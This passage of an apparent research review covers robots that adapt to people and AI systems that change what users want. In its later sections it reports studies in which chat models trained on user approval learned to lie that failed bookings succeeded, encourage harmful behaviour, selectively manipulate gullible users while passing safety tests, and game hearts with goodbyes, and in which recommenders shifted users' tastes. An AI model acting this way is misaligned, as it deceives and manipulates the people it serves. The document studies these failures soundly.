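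The bounded-memory model assumes that a person's adaptability stays the same throughout a task. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that it might rise over a longer period, because people who saw the robot accommodate them would trust it more and become more willing to follow it. They tested this by having 43 people carry the table in two sessions. Trust did rise among those who had insisted on their own plan in the first session, but only 13% of them switched plans in the second. The overall share who followed the robot rose only from 47% to 53% (p = 0.518).

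Another 58 people carried the table and then did a different task, in which they met the robot in a hallway and the two had to pass on opposite sides. Of those who had refused to give way while carrying the table, 79% also refused in the hallway. Several said they expected the robot to give way again, and one wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

Differences in stubbornness may contribute to these results but don't explain them well on their own. In a separate group of 65 people who did only the hallway task, 48% adapted to the robot. If the table task had only separated flexible people from stubborn ones, the flexible people should have adapted in the hallway at a rate well above 48%. Their rate was 50%, and the others' was 21%. The overall rate was therefore probably below 48%, as it would be if some people had learned that holding out works. The groups are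 too small to rule out chance, but the comments also suggest that some people learned this.

This is the same kind of human adaptation that reduced the merging car's influence on drivers. A robot that gives way to people who insist also teaches them to insist. Its model can't represent this because it treats a refusal as evidence of a fixed trait, not as a possible result of the robot's earlier behaviour. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people may become less adaptable as they come to see the robot as more adaptable, but they left testing this to later work.

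### What if the robot is wrong?

Both models assume that the robot knows the right answer, which in the table-clearing game means the true payoffs. The researchers defend this by pointing to security games, in which experts had successfully specified the payoffs in advance. The assumption is reasonable for a motor's lifting limit, which the manufacturer knows and the woman cannot see.

It is less reasonable when the robot is assumed to know which plan is better overall. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the robot in their adaptation studies as an equal partner that may have information the person lacks, in which case it should maximize its own reward instead of hers. But the person may also know something the robot doesn't. In the joystick study, the "better" bottle was whichever one the person hadn't chosen, so the performance scores measured how often people gave up their choice, not whether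 anyone benefited. In the hallway study, the researchers always gave the robot the side the person preferred. Some people refused to move, saying that one should walk on the right. They were correct by ordinary standards, but the model counted them as non-adaptable.

An assistance game would lead to the opposite mistake with the full bottle, because it uses the person's reward as the standard but doesn't model what she gets wrong about the robot. In a real kitchen, the person and the robot are each likely to know something the other doesn't.

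### Failing on purpose

The robot that tries to lift the full bottle isn't deceiving anyone about its abilities, because it really can't lift the bottle. That makes it different from the car that kept drivers guessing about whether it would brake. But the robot expects its attempt to fail, and the experiment measured objects in bins, not how people would feel if they learned that the failure was deliberate.

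The case for failing also depends on failures doing little damage. In the example with rows A and B, suppose that every unsuccessful attempt at B also breaks something worth 10 points. Revealing B then loses points over six rounds, breaks even over seven, and gains points only over eight or more. A robot that dropped someone's cups to teach them what it can do would need to work with them for a long time to justify the damage.

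Failing can also be a mistake if people learn more slowly than the robot expects. Over three rounds of the table-clearing task, trying both bottles is the best policy only if α is above about 63%. Below that, the robot should do nothing. The researchers guessed 90%, well above this threshold, but 73% of people emptied the bottle in the second round, which is not far above it, and those people had heard an explanation. The researchers note that α depends on the task and the people, so it might differ for a group recruited outside a university campus.

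Tian and colleagues avoid choosing such a number by hand. They recorded people's first attempts at operating an unfamiliar robot and fitted a neural network to how their understanding seemed to change from moment to moment. This method doesn't require assuming that people learn a whole fact at once or reason like ideal statisticians. But the network describes learning only in the kind of task it was trained on, so a new task would require new recordings.

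A robot could also show its limits without causing an accident. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, generated movements that show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. Their program searches for the movement most like a successful attempt that stays within the robot's physical limits. In a user study, these movements improved people's opinion of the robot and their willingness to work with it again. In the first round, such a movement might have taught people about the full bottle without the robot touching their cups.

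Telling people is even simpler. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) extends the bounded-memory model to a robot that can either give a command, such as asking the person to turn the table clockwise, or say that it thinks it knows the best way. The model gives each person a separate probability of obeying commands, because someone who resists a robot's movements may still do what it asks. With a full bottle, speaking would probably work better than a failed lift, since the robot could tell the woman both what went wrong and what to do. In the table-clearing experiment, an experimenter supplied the explanation, so the experiment did not test the effect of the failure alone.

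## Helpers that take over part of the work

A robot that successfully helps someone can also change what she does next, because she now has time or energy for something else. Recordings of people without a robot don't show this change, so a helper that learns a household's routine from them may prepare for a step that the person no longer takes. The non-reactive assumption fails here, but the fixed-reward assumption can still hold, since she may have wanted to cook all along but never had the time.

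The evidence on how much household help changes people's routines is mixed. NSF's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* describes a year-long study in which Jodi Forlizzi gave six families either a Roomba robot vacuum or a handheld stick vacuum. The Roomba changed who cleaned and when, and some families began keeping clutter off the floor so the robot could get under the furniture. The stick vacuum changed nobody's routine. But *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?* (Bauwens and Fink, 2012) reports that only three of nine households given Roombas fully adopted them. Those three did less vacuuming by other means, and the researchers saw no major change in how the households lived.

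Historians of housework have argued over the same question. According to *Appliances and their impact*, Vanek claimed in 1974 that time spent on housework had barely changed since 1926, even though almost every known appliance spread in that time. If so, households must have spent the time they saved on more housework. Gershuny and Robinson argued instead that domestic technology significantly reduced women's routine housework between 1965 and 1985. Neither side had direct data on which households owned the appliances.

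The evidence that people take on new work is clearer in software. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers. They estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI model. These are guesses by employees of the company that sells Claude, and the survey could not establish where any saved time went.

### Scoring a robot against a recording

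Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, study household robots that decide for themselves what needs doing. They judge such a robot by comparing what happens with what would have happened without it:

benefit = change in the value of the goals achieved − change in the effort required

A robot can therefore help a person by saving her effort on something she would have done anyway, or by giving her time for something she would otherwise have missed.

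Most earlier work on these robots used offline evaluation, which can only measure the first kind of help. The program replays a recording of someone living without a robot and checks each robot action against what the person did next. If she took a bowl to the table at 8:10, a robot that chose to move it there just beforehand gets credit. This is like testing a driverless car among replayed traffic. Offline evaluation assumes that the home stays as it was in the recording and that the person keeps pursuing the recorded goals.

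The first of these assumptions fails when the robot makes a mistake. If it puts the bowl in the wrong cupboard, it faces a kitchen unlike any in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. In Patel and Chernova's model, every mistake raises the error rate by a fixed amount. A robot that starts with an error rate of 10% and adds 5 percentage points per mistake would reach 100% after 18 mistakes, which takes about 51 actions on average. The model is pessimistic because neither the robot nor the person ever corrects a mistake, while offline evaluation is too optimistic because it returns the kitchen to its recorded state after every action.

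### When she starts cooking

The assumption about goals can fail even if the robot does everything correctly. Suppose a woman comes home each evening, washes the dishes and then rests with a book. Resting is worth 5 points to her, minus 1 for the effort of fetching her book and a blanket. Cooking a proper dinner would be worth 12 points, minus 6 for effort, but she has time to cook only if someone else does the dishes, and cooking would leave her no time to rest.

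A robot takes over the dishes and has time for one more job. It can bring the book and blanket to the sofa, or it can halve the effort of cooking dinner by preparing the ingredients.

| Robot's second job | Value if she rests, as recorded | Value if she cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the book and blanket | 5 | 6 |
| Prepares the ingredients | 4 | 9 |

Offline evaluation uses only the middle column, so it favours the book and blanket. But once the dishes are done, she compares 5 points for resting with 6 for cooking, and starts to cook. The robot is in the living room with a blanket when she could use its help in the kitchen. The evening is worth 6 points to her, and it could have been worth 9.

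Patel and Chernova state this as a theorem. Let V(π, g) be the value of robot policy π when the person pursues goals g. Let g₀ be the recorded goals and H(π) the goals she adopts when the robot follows π. Then

offline choice = the π that maximizes V(π, g₀)

best choice = the π that maximizes V(π, H(π))

By the theorem, the best choice does at least as well as the offline choice when the person is free to change her goals. This is almost true by definition, because the offline choice is one of the policies from which the best is chosen. The more useful part of the theorem is that the best choice is strictly better whenever the person takes up goals that the offline choice doesn't serve as well as possible.

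The published proof of that part leaves out a step. Another policy may serve her new goals better, but switching to it could make her change goals again. A second change does no harm if she always picks the goals that are best for her, because she could keep her current goals and get the higher value, so she will change them only for something at least as good. The argument also holds only if the robot's effort carries no penalty, as Patel and Chernova assume. Otherwise, her best choice might not be best for the two of them together.

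They also draw the corollary that the offline choice is best if nothing the robot does affects her goals. That is correct, but they add that the offline choice loses value precisely when the person changes her goals in response to it, which is wrong. Her goals can change without any loss. She might spend the free time on a run, which the robot can't help with, and then no other policy would have done better. The robot can also miss an opportunity while she carries on exactly as recorded. If dinner is worth 10 points instead of 12, cooking is worth only 4 when the robot brings the blanket, so she rests and gets 5. If the robot had prepared the ingredients, she would have cooked and got 7. An engineer who checked whether people still followed their old routines would miss this loss.

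### Simulated households

To measure the effect of replay, Patel and Chernova built a simulation in which the person responds to the robot. It uses HOMER+, a dataset of routines for three simulated households over several weeks, and the robot only moves objects. In one version, a "scripted" person follows the recorded plan but skips any move the robot has already made, and collects things from wherever the robot left them. In the other, OpenAI's small language model gpt-4o-mini determines whether the person leaves an object where the robot put it, puts it back, or takes it where she will need it.

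Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, did much worse in this simulation than offline. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a robot makes many useful moves and few wrong ones. SLaTe-PRO fell from 0.63 offline to 0.26 with the scripted person and 0.22 with the language model. STREAK fell from 0.68 to 0.30 and 0.002, respectively.

People's reactions account for only part of this drop. Even a robot that knew exactly what the person would move next scored only 0.65 with the scripted person and 0.62 with the language model, because it couldn't get ahead of several moves made in quick succession. STREAK's offline score was higher than either, so offline scores can't be compared directly with these. The gap between 0.22 and 0.62 is still large.

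The effect on the person's workload is easier to interpret. In this table, "saved" is the number of moves the robot spared her minus the extra moves she made to undo its work. "Disturbed" is the number of moves she still made, but from an unexpected place. Both are given as percentages of the moves she would have made alone.

| Robot | Scripted person: saved | Scripted person: disturbed | Language model: saved | Language model: disturbed |
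|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | 48.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| GAP | 30.8% | 10.1% | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Knows her next moves | 51.3% | 8.8% | 44.4% | 8.2% |

With STREAK, the person simulated by the language model made a net 160 extra moves for every 100 she would have made alone, so she would have been better off switching the robot off.

GAP is Patel and Chernova's method. A language model reads the log of moved objects and groups them into activities, such as a cereal or oatmeal breakfast. The program learns the usual steps of each activity, estimates which activity is under way and predicts which will come next. If the person keeps putting an object back, the robot becomes less likely to move it again. Asking gpt-4o-mini what to move gave a result of −174.5% with the language-model person, so GAP's advantage doesn't come from using a language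 model alone. A newer model might do much better.

Recordings of an unaided person were good training data in one separate test, which complicates the case against them. The robot only watched the scripted person until the last five days, so all its training data showed her without help. GAP then saved 36.1% of her moves, compared with 30.8% when it had been acting and retraining all along, though it also disturbed more of them (16.0% against 10.1%). The recordings probably worked well because the scripted person still wanted exactly the same things as when she was recorded.

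Neither simulated person can take up a new goal. The language model can at most bring a planned activity forward. The experiments therefore show how a robot's mistakes and a person's corrections disrupt a method that did well offline, but they don't test the theorem about goals. Patel and Chernova say that testing it would require long studies of real people living with robots. Until someone runs those studies, we won't know how much harm aiming at recorded goals does.

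### Building an unknown house

*AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, trains a helper with people who respond to its work but whose goal stays fixed. They play an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft. The person sees a plan of a house, and the helper has to work out what she is building from the blocks she places and breaks. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with ten block types (counting air), which allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct action earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

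The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but the resulting helper built almost nothing. Early in training, it could not tell what the house should look like, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong and it learned to place very few. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warned that this reward could give the helper an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

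Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then simulates sequences of actions and chooses the most promising, using Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method used by the game-playing program AlphaZero. In tests with a simulated person, this helper built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

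Models of the person that only maximized reward predicted people's actions poorly and built nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while real people built 80% of it. A network trained to imitate recordings of people predicted their actions well but built only 41% in that time. The researchers chose a combination called piKL, in which the imitating network suggests actions and tree search chooses ones that make progress. It built 75%. The recordings came from 18 sessions with five people, and half of the sessions included a human helper.

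This model lets the person adapt to what the helper has already done. She can see which blocks are in place and who put them there, so she won't rebuild a finished wall and can break a misplaced block. But like the learner in Tian and colleagues' model, she plans as if the helper will do nothing more. Her planning therefore gives her no reason to leave the roof to the helper, though the imitating network may have learned to leave some work from the sessions with a human helper. Her goal is always the same house, so she can't decide to add a porch if the helper saves her half an hour.

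The researchers used this simulated person to compare their helper with two others modelled on how companies train AI assistants. One predicted what a person would do next and did it when confident, much like a code-completion tool. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate a human helper.

| Helper | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|
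| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The helper trained by imitation learned from only about nine recorded sessions of human help, so the comparison with it is less informative than it looks. Companies that train chat assistants have far more examples.

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating helper, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They used significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating helper and 4.0 for the human. Several liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones too.

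The experimenters chose the house, so the study can't show what people would have done with the effort they saved. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistance game that could represent such choices. It replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the interaction. A user might ask for cake ingredients, then say the cake is vanilla and for 12 people, and later add that it must contain no dairy. A language model proposes possible goals from the conversation, drops unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

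This relaxes the fixed-reward assumption in the mathematics, but the example doesn't require relaxing it. The user probably knew from the start that one of her guests couldn't eat dairy but hadn't mentioned it. The method also learns about new goals from what the user says, and doesn't predict which goals its help will lead to. A household robot using it would find out about dinner when the woman mentioned it, perhaps after taking the blanket to the sofa.

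### A partner with a task of her own

Another approach is to give the robot a task and assume as little as possible about the person's. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot must repeatedly reach an arrangement with at least four cells filled and no two filled cells side by side. The person has a different aim that the robot doesn't know, such as filling a diagonal.

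The robot could fill the middle cell of each side, or the four corners and the centre. Only the second arrangement contains a diagonal, so if the robot kept to the first while the person kept working on a diagonal, neither might ever finish. The researchers therefore give the robot a strategy template, a set of rules that many different plans satisfy, instead of a single plan. Their program calculates the template before the task starts. The rules forbid some actions, limit how many times the robot can take others, and require it to keep trying certain actions if it keeps returning to the same situation.

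Within these rules, the robot chooses at random. If the person's actions keep one choice from making progress, the robot will eventually return to the same position and may try another. This is a very simple kind of adaptation, because the robot never infers what the person wants. It has no model of her reward, so she can change her goal halfway through without making any of its assumptions false.

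A second template describes what the robot needs from the person. The robot tracks how often she breaks its rules and asks for help only when that frequency exceeds a threshold α. In the grid, a display might suggest that she remove a particular block. The robot warns her immediately about any move that would make its task impossible. Gitelson and colleagues prove that the robot will complete its task again and again as long as the person eventually follows this guidance.

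They tested the method with a simulated person in Overcooked, a game about cooking soup, using three pairs of recipes:

- **Same recipe:** both wanted three onions. Both were satisfied throughout, and the robot never asked for anything.
- **Compatible recipes:** the robot wanted at least two onions and the person at most two, so a soup with exactly two suited both. The robot got its recipe more than 70% of the time even when it seldom asked for help. With more frequent requests, the rate at which both were satisfied rose to as much as 95%.
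- **Incompatible recipes:** the robot wanted three onions and the person two. With α at 0.07, each got the right soup about half the time, in effect by taking turns.

In the compatible case, the robot gives guidance when the person's habits interfere with its recipe, even though some soup would suit them both. A lower α brings the soup closer to the robot's recipe, and in the incompatible case this takes it further from the person's. Whoever sets α therefore decides how much the person's recipe matters compared with the robot's.

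The simulated cook also kept the same recipe throughout. A real cook who saw that the robot was handling the soup well might start on dessert. The robot could keep adapting to her moves, but if it needed her to clear a pot, its guarantee would depend on her leaving the dessert to do it.

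## Chat assistants and recommenders that change what users want

A woman who starts cooking because a robot has done the dishes may have wanted to cook all along. Alice, the opening example in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing rewards, is harder to explain that way. For her health, she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. She may have changed her mind on her own. But if the assistant was trained to keep her satisfied, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice is now content, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

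Here the fixed-reward assumption itself fails. A system that makes it could predict all of Alice's reactions correctly and still be unable to represent that she used to want something else.

### One action, two scores

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. A dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) has a separate reward function for each value of θ, and its rule covers changes in θ as well. In slightly simplified notation:

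P(next x, next θ | x, θ, r)

reward of action r, as judged by θ = H(x, r; θ)

As before, x is the state and r is the machine's action. Here θ covers everything about the person that affects her judgment.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his usual self. The two Bobs score the system's actions differently:

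| System's action | Usual Bob's score | Conspiracy theorist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose each step is a day, the system runs for ten days, and Bob starts as his usual self. The total then depends on which Bob gives the scores:

| System's plan | Bob at the start | Bob as he is each day | Bob at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
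| Does nothing for ten days | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories for ten days | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the middle column, the second plan loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine. No plan is best for both Bobs, so an engineer has to decide which Bob's scores to use.

One could object that a Bob who dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist would score the first day far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the Bob who has become one could then raise his own scores to compensate, and so on without end. Adding the scores of different selves also assumes that a point means the same to each of them, which philosophers dispute.

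### Eight ways to choose

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose reward the machine should maximize.

One of these notions, initial reward, uses only the person's reward function at the start. It protects Bob if he starts as his usual self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, the system will keep him that way and pull him back if he drifts away from those beliefs. Asking him again later may not help, since by then he wants to stay as he is. Initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, badly wants to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he has come to hate it.

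Real-time reward, one of three notions that use the person's current reward function, scores each day by the reward function Bob has that day and adds up the scores. Over n days, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100(n − 1) − 100 points and doing nothing earns 10n, so changing Bob scores higher if n is at least 3. The paper proves a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

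Myopic reward avoids this by looking only one step ahead. It does not influence the usual Bob, but it can favour clickbait, which gets a click today and later makes the reader trust the site less. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. Constrained real-time reward requires θ to develop exactly as it would if the machine did nothing. This rules out influence by definition, and in most of the paper's examples the only option left is to do nothing.

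Final reward scores everything by the person's preferences at the end, which is reasonable because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. It also gives the machine the most freedom to shape those preferences. Even when the machine has only one day, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, because the score depends on Bob's preferences after the machine has acted.

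The remaining three can use reward functions that the person never actually has. Natural shifts reward uses the ones she would have had without the machine. Privileged reward uses one that the designer considers correct, such as what she would want if she were free of cognitive biases. ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, allows a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those policies, the machine must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

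| Notion | What happens to the usual Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Real-time reward | Made a conspiracy theorist | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Left alone | Left alone |
| Final reward | Made a conspiracy theorist | Pushed into poetry until the last step |
| Natural shifts reward | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
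| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only two that reliably leave both men alone, but they don't help Diana. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she gives a nudge −100 points, but the nudge energizes her, and she then gives it 100. Her numbers and the rules for how she changes are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike. If it gets Diana to exercise, it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

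This result matters more than the verdicts on the eight notions because it would also apply to a ninth notion. But it depends on the model leaving out whatever makes the two cases seem different, such as whether Diana signed up for the trainer. A more detailed model could include such details, but engineers would have to know in advance which ones matter.

### How training chooses without anyone deciding

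Few engineers consciously choose one of these notions, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the training method determines which one they use. A recommender trained to maximize clicks over a long period uses real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Chat models often learn from people who compare finished answers. This resembles final reward, since people can prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides its mistakes. A company could instead learn a user's reward function first and then train a chatbot to maximize it over long conversations, which is initial reward. If a therapy chatbot is trained this way and its user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them.

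All of these methods can change people without being instructed to. The training program receives a stream of scores, which doesn't show whether the Bob giving them has changed. The program therefore can't distinguish a change in Bob that raises later scores from any other change in its surroundings that does the same.

### A recommender that moves its users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a recommender would learn to change what users want. It simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender chose a mix of content and the user picked an item. The user's tastes could then shift towards ones she expected the feed to satisfy. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender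 could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes there.

One recommender learned to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over all ten steps. The researchers scored the content each recommender chose by the user's current tastes, by her initial tastes, and by the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. They used the random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

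| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender gathered users in one part of the circle. They liked what it showed them, but those recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalized version learned to maximize all three scores together, so its high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising. Its engagement was 30% lower than the unpenalized version's. The paper calls this a slight expense, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

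A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated sessions to infer those tastes and predict how they would shift under a new recommender. A penalized recommender trained only on the network's predictions did almost as well, with a total of 15.5 across the three scores compared with 16.1. The network underestimated the problem with the unpenalized long-term recommender. It predicted a score of 1.28 by users' initial tastes, when the true score was −0.08, but it still ranked the penalized recommender higher.

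The experiment's environment rewards shifting users' tastes by design, so the results show that a recommender can learn to do this, but not how often real ones do. The penalty also fails to distinguish harmful changes in taste from harmless ones. If a recommender gives a user a taste for opera, she counts as harmed if she would never have discovered it from a random feed.

### Chat models that learn whom to manipulate

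Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on language models. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. It learned something different in each of four settings:

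- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

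In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did, and gave each user a short description hinting at whether she was gullible or independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

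The model influenced undecided people only in the advice setting. The therapy users already wanted to do harmful things, and the booking users ended up with a false belief, so most of these results are not preference change. The experiment most clearly shows that training a model on approval teaches it to do whatever earns approval, which could include changing people's preferences.

The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the model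 stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The training also used conversations of only one or two turns. When conversations ran to as many as ten turns, training became too unstable to increase harmful behaviour much.

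### What happens with real users

Meta has trained chat models on its own users' approval. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward for training chat models, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested the chat models on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

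| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. To address this, the researchers used a lower weight. They also suggest, but have not tried, rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness.

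The Meta study confirms with real people that training on approval can favour behaviour that earns approval without helping. It doesn't show that the model changed what anyone wanted, because users were already leaving hearts at goodbyes. But hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and there is separate evidence that an AI companion can change what people want.

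That evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warm versions expressed emotions and took an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and the participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

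In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. After four weeks, people with a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how they felt at the start. They were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their psychological health was no better. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later.

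Participants were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot, so the difference in what they wanted is good evidence that the chatbot caused it. The effect is modest. Overall, 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, but this includes people who talked to the cold versions. The warm versions increased the share of such people by roughly 4 percentage points.

The timing matters for training because companies usually collect ratings of single conversations, where the warm versions had their biggest advantage. As with clickbait, a longer horizon would correct this if the reward were how much people like the chatbot. But it would make the problem worse if the reward were how often they come back, because the desire to return can grow while enjoyment fades. Han and colleagues list retention among the signals that future training could use.

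Flattery may also affect how people feel about one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect over time, in research that included weekly follow-ups with people assigned to a particular chatbot. In a much shorter experiment, described in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people talked to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for at most four minutes before making a decision. An experiment that short can detect a changed decision, but not a lasting change in what someone wants.

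None of these studies tracked what real users wanted while a model trained on their feedback. Kirk and colleagues found that participants' wants changed, but the chatbot wasn't trained on their ratings. Meta trained a chatbot on feedback from its users, but nobody measured whether what they wanted changed.

### When is it acceptable to change someone?

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the seemingly safe rule that machines should never change what people want. Schools try to teach children fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. They also argue that any way of presenting choices affects what people come to want, so no design is neutral. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this, noting that changing the user may be the whole point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

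Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD in particular, saying that inaction always satisfies it and that it would therefore often recommend doing nothing. They are right that inaction always survives the veto, but the rule rejects it if another policy is better for some self and worse for none. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, the rule chooses influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. The assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so he drinks two. The rule thus permits frightening Charlie for his own good, and the paper expresses uncertainty about whether that is acceptable.

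Giving every self a veto could also block influence that most people would welcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average for at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and a committed conspiracy theorist might well have vetoed it.

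The two cases may differ in method, since a person can check an argument and reject it, but this is hard to turn into a rule. In another cited experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. Arguments tailored that well could also persuade people of false conclusions. In a third experiment, people's views shifted after they wrote with help from an opinionated language model, which can happen without any argument.

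Another approach counts all the selves without giving any of them a veto. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. Suppose Bob's first self gets weight w and his last self gets the rest. Over ten days, the conspiracy plan is worth −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w), and doing nothing is worth 100. The system leaves Bob alone only if w is at least 0.45. The same weight would leave Diana on the couch, so anyone who wants the system to treat them differently would still have to justify using different weights.

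### Endorsement and social norms

Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit is reflective endorsement: when she looks back from the end, she should not strongly prefer that things had gone differently. Reflective endorsement alone has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far a system may shift someone's beliefs and preferences. These extra limits would protect Bob, but somebody has to decide how strict they should be.

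Another of their limits is inner coherence, meaning that a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict. This could separate Diana from Bob. If she thinks of herself as an active person, exercising brings her wants into line with her identity, while conspiracy theories do nothing similar for him. But a system could also satisfy the limit in the wrong way. Alice's craving for fast food conflicts with her concern for her health, and an assistant can make her coherent by talking her out of the concern, a result she would then endorse.

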